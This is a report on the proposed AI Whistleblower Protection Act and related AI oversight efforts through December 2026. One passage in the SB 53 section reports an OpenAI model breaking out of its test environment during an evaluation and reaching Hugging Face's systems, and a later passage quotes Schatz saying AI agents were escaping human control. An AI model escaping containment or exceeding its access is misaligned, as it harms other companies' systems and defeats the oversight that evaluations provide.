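The letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024) asked OpenAI about its own policies, while the bill would create rights against every employer. The difference is clearest on retaliation. Kwon had answered question 6 by pointing to OpenAI's employee handbook, which the company can rewrite, unlike a federal law. Warren and Trahan had asked about a handbook that conflicted with an employee's contract. The bill would settle that question too, because neither document could take away the right to make a protected report. It would not require any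 company to set up a hotline like OpenAI's.

The bill also deals indirectly with the theft of models, the subject of question 5. It would protect an employee who told Congress that their company's security was poor. The senators had asked in question 4 whether any employee had raised such concerns, and the bill would make it safer for employees to tell them directly. The bill sets no security standard and would not require a company to describe its defences.

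The bill does not address most of the letter's other questions. It does not require outside testing, early access for government or assessments of a model's effects after release. It would not necessarily protect an employee who reported that OpenAI had broken its promise of computing power for safety research. Breaking a voluntary promise does not in itself violate federal law, so the employee would have to show, for example, that OpenAI had also misled investors or failed to respond adequately to a specific danger.

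#### Non-disparagement agreements

In Question 2, OpenAI was asked not to enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. The bill does not ban these agreements or NDAs. Under the bill, no contract can waive or alter the rights the bill creates, and no employer can force a whistleblower into arbitration, a private process outside the courts, before she seeks relief. A company could not use an NDA to punish someone for reporting to Congress, but it could still enforce the NDA against someone who gave the same information to a newspaper.

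Bullock and Arnold think this clearly resolves the problem for reports that the bill protects. Sayidali and colleagues disagree, because an agreement can silence people even when no court would enforce it. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that sweeping NDAs deter employees who do not know the terms are unenforceable. Under the bill, a company could still give departing staff terms as broad as OpenAI's and rely on the staff not knowing the law.

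#### Public statements and tender offers

In question 3, the senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to penalise employees who "publicly raise concerns", such as the power to exclude them from tender offers. The bill does not protect someone who speaks only in public, so a former employee who criticised OpenAI's safety work in an interview and was then barred from selling shares in the next tender offer would have no claim under it.

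The answer is less certain if she had reported the same concerns to a regulator. The bill covers former employees and bans direct or indirect discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". Excluding a former employee from a sale open to others because she went to a regulator seems to fit those words. The court might also be able to let her sell, since it can order any appropriate remedy.

An employer could point out that the bill does not mention equity or tender offers. It could claim that it was dealing with her as a shareholder rather than as a former employee, especially if a separate holding company managed the shares, as at OpenAI. It could also argue that she had lost nothing measurable, since she still owned her shares and they had no market price. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the bill covers the cancellation of equity, and warn that a court might treat the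 value of private shares as speculative. The bill's broad wording gives the former employee the better case, but she might spend years in court before learning whether she could sell.

Even a favourable ruling would not have covered Kokotajlo's situation in 2024. He risked his equity by refusing to sign an exit agreement, and the bill does not protect that refusal. He would have needed to show that OpenAI was punishing him for a report to the government or to someone with authority inside the company.

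#### Whether Schatz connected the letter to the bill

No public source appears to quote Schatz linking his letter to the bill. The only background in Grassley's press release is his own August 2024 letter to Altman, which does not mention the letter from Schatz's group. Bullock and Arnold trace the bill to the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. They say the dispute helped convince a number of lawmakers that new legislation was needed, but they do not name Schatz among them.

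## The bill and Schatz's AI policy from June 2025 to December 2026

On 10 June 2025, less than a month after Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in support of it. Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, chaired the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, which could hold a hearing on the bill. No hearing or vote appears to have followed.

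### The bill in committee

The signers included whistleblower organisations such as the Government Accountability Project, AI policy groups such as Encode AI, and the National Employment Law Project. No AI company signed. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a guide to the bill by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, gives the letter's date, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes from it. The groups argued that employees, rather than regulators, had consistently been among the first to warn about new technologies, and that these employees' disclosures were "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal". The Right to Warn signers had also complained that existing law did not protect such disclosures.

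A year later the bill had hardly moved. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a bill-tracking page updated on 5 June 2026, lists only one action, the referral to Cassidy's committee on the day Grassley introduced the bill. The bill was still at the committee stage in July, according to U.S. Congress records. It had gained one cosponsor, a Michigan Democrat (either Gary Peters or Elissa Slotkin) who joined in about September 2025, bringing the total to four Democrats and two Republicans. Only one of the six cosponsors sat on the 23-member committee that could advance the bill.

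Open opposition is hard to find. LegisLetter lists only BSA, a software trade association, as lobbying on the bill, with eight filings. Groups name the bills they worked on in lobbying reports but need not disclose which side they took. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have taken a public position on the bill.

### The attempt to attach it to the defence bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried to bypass Cassidy's committee by submitting Senate amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027. Senators often try to attach other measures to the NDAA, the annual defence policy bill, because Congress treats it as essential. Sayidali and colleagues described the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those in the 2025 bill and considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

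The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June shows that the Senate ordered amendment 6115 "to lie on the table", which meant that a senator could call it up later. Senators submitted more than 230 amendments to the defence bill that day. To become law, the amendment's text would have to be added to the Senate's bill, remain there after negotiations with the House, and be in the version that the president signed. It is unclear whether the Senate ever took up the amendment, or whether its text reached a final defence bill by December 2026.

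Schatz's name was not on amendment 6115 when Grassley submitted it. Schatz was working on the defence bill that day, submitting at least three amendments of his own and joining another led by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican. But Blackburn, Klobuchar and Hawley, the other original cosponsors of the whistleblower bill, did not sign amendment 6115 either, so his absence is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. He could also have joined later, since the Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July shows senators still adding their names to other amendments.

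The 2025 bill offers reinstatement and double back pay, and it covers current and former independent contractors, as Sayidali and two colleagues acknowledged in a paper with Mark Gitau. A month later, the same three wrote that the NDAA version strengthens the federal approach by "extending protection to contractors as well as employees" and by providing meaningful remedies. Neither would be new, so their remark makes more sense as a comparison with California's AI safety law, SB 53, which they discuss immediately before it.

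### The danger threshold in California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and protects some employees of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the law protects a warning about danger only if the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Under the federal bill, the danger must be "substantial and specific". Courts have interpreted that phrase for decades in cases brought by federal employees and have not required the danger to be catastrophic.

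The difference could decide whether a whistleblower is protected. In 2026, an OpenAI model used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had seen this coming and warned a federal agency, she would need, under SB 53's danger test, reason to believe that the result could be mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Under the federal bill, a credible prospect of the model breaking into other companies' computers might be enough. She would also have to meet the bill's requirement that the company had failed to respond appropriately.

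OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* also prefers the federal bill, on the grounds that it protects more people and a wider range of disclosures while respecting employers' legitimate interests, including trade secrets. California law is stronger when a company has broken a state rule, because it protects an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 to the authorities, and the federal bill might not.

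For that reason, proposals to override state AI laws matter to whistleblowers too. In June 2026 Obernolte, who had introduced the House version of the whistleblower bill, released a broader draft with Lori Trahan, who had questioned Altman alongside Elizabeth Warren in 2024. The text from Obernolte's office, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), contains a section on "anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers" and rules on transparency and independent audits. The draft would also pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill stronger than the draft on whistleblowing.

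A coalition of whistleblower groups had already warned against pre-emption in a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025). The groups wrote that states had set safety standards in the absence of federal action, and that pre-emption would eliminate those standards. Employees could then report violations of fewer rules. A federal whistleblower law with a danger test would make up for some of that loss, but it would not replace the standards.

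### Changes that supporters want

Most of the published criticism comes from people who want Congress to pass the bill. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the bill still had three significant gaps, each of which Congress could close with tools from other whistleblower laws. Their concerns include the bill's treatment of outside researchers, restrictive agreements and equity. The July paper by Gitau and colleagues proposes wording for all of these.

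The paper would extend protection to outside researchers by covering anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would include the staff of an independent testing organisation who found that a developer had reported their results selectively. An unpaid researcher with no written agreement would remain unprotected. Grassley dealt with a similar problem after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, when he and Leahy complained that the Labor Department had read the act's whistleblower provision too narrowly. The department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the public company itself. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

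Gitau and colleagues base their proposal on restrictive agreements partly on the SEC rule at the centre of the 2024 complaint against OpenAI. They would make it unlawful to impede or discourage a protected report, including by "imposing" or "maintaining" an agreement that an employee could reasonably read as forbidding such a report. The present bill helps an employee who has already reported and whose employer then invokes the contract. The proposal would make the contract itself a violation, so it could also help employees who had stayed silent because they believed their contract forbade reporting. Companies could still use non-disparagement agreements to restrict criticism that the bill does not protect.

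The equity proposal would add shares and similar compensation to the definition of back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. An engineer who earns that amount, half of it in equity, might be out of work for a year after an unlawful dismissal. Her double back pay would be about $557,000 if a court counted only her cash salary, and about $1.1 million if it also counted her equity. She could not be sure of receiving the larger sum, because in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a recent case the paper cites, the court held that stock options were not wages.

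#### Proof, penalties and public disclosure

Several other proposals in the July paper would go further than closing gaps in coverage. One would have courts presume retaliation if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer could prove otherwise. California already has such a rule. Sayidali and colleagues show why timing matters with a case from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If her objections qualified as a protected report, the presumption would require the company to produce evidence for its account from the start, though it would not settle who was right.

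Gitau and colleagues also want fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and prison terms for individuals who retaliate deliberately. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation, far more than most dismissed employees could recover in back pay. Another proposal would protect foreign employees whose right to stay in the United States depends on their employer. An employee who filed a complaint and could credibly show that retaliation had put her visa at risk would be allowed to work and protected from removal for up to two years, renewable while her case continued.

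The most ambitious change would protect some public disclosures. An employee could go to the press if official channels had failed to act within a reasonable time, if she reasonably believed that there was an imminent and serious danger, or if she reasonably believed that using those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. Disclosures of classified information would not be protected. This comes close to what the Right to Warn signers wanted, and it would help protect the kind of public criticism that Schatz's group asked OpenAI to tolerate in 2024. Gitau and colleagues concede that such a protection would be unprecedented in the United States. It also revives the objection that competitors could learn a company's secrets from the press, which an exception for classified information would not prevent.

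The procedure that the bill borrows from airline law already lets the Labor Department order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause. That makes one of their requests, a way to restore an employee's position while her case is still under way, less necessary than it looks.

Neither Grassley nor Coons appears to have replied publicly to these suggestions, and both papers came out after the senators submitted their amendment. Some changes, such as the one on equity, would mostly clarify remedies that the bill already offers. Large fines and prison terms would be harder to add without losing support, since the bill appealed to both parties partly because it required little of companies.

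### Schatz's other AI proposals

Schatz kept asking companies for voluntary commitments after he cosponsored the bill. He and Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Luka, Character.AI and xAI, and asked for replies by 8 January 2026. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, and Coons also signed the letters. The immediate cause was reports of chatbots encouraging children to harm themselves, according to *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, from Schatz's office. The senators doubted that companies struggling with fairly well-understood risks could manage more complex ones.

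The senators concentrated on model and system cards, which describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it. They compared the cards to nutrition labels and complained that companies did not always publish them when a product launched or update them afterwards. Developers also decided for themselves whether a release was major or minor. The senators wanted timely, consistent disclosures and research into chatbots' long-term effects on users. Schatz had also said in his statement on the whistleblower bill that the public needed to know about AI's risks, but here he asked the companies to provide the information themselves.

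In March 2026, Schatz and five other Democrats, including Coons and Andy Kim of New Jersey, introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal an executive order from December 2025. In that order, President Trump sought to discourage states from regulating AI, partly by withholding federal funds. *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*, published by Schatz's office, quotes him as saying that Congress had a responsibility to get the technology right, but that states "must not be penalized for acting in the public interest" in the meantime. He did not mention whistleblowers, but the act would help preserve state laws such as SB 53, which protected AI employees while the federal whistleblower bill waited in committee. Unlike that bill, the GUARDRAILS Act had no Republican cosponsor in the Senate when Schatz introduced it.

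#### The autumn 2026 bill on AI safety

By the autumn Schatz wanted binding federal rules. Senators from both parties had been negotiating AI safety legislation, but Everett and Gold (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the talks had stalled and a bipartisan bill might not appear before the November election. Schatz, Warner and Kim then tried to force a vote on their own bill. Their bill would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require companies to share new models with the federal government before releasing them to the public.

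A Republican objection blocked the attempt, and Warner said he would keep pushing, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The senators had probably asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no member objects. The objection therefore doesn't show that a majority opposed the bill.

Schatz explained his reasons in an interview with the Honolulu news site Civil Beat, published on 5 October as *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). He called AI perhaps the most transformative technology in human history and said that Congress needed to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happened. He said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, were already escaping human control and causing real harm, and that the companies developing the technology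 should not be left to regulate themselves.

In July 2024 Schatz and his colleagues had only asked OpenAI whether it would let government agencies test its next model. The 2026 bill would have legally required companies to share every new model. Grube describes the safety board and the duty to share models but mentions no protection for whistleblowers. The two bills could work together, since an employee could tell the government if her company withheld a model or misrepresented it. If the duty to share became federal law, breaking it would count as an AI violation under the whistleblower bill, and the employee would not need to prove a specific danger.

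### The end of the 119th Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, its House companion, the GUARDRAILS Act and the safety board bill will lapse if Congress has not passed them by the end of the 119th Congress on 3 January 2027. To revive the whistleblower bill, a senator would have to reintroduce it under a new number, and its cosponsors would have to sign on again. Either Grassley or Schatz could reintroduce it, since both their terms run until January 2029, but no public plan to do so had appeared by early December 2026. The bill's protections could still become law before the deadline if Congress included the text of amendment 6115 in a final defence bill and the president signed it.
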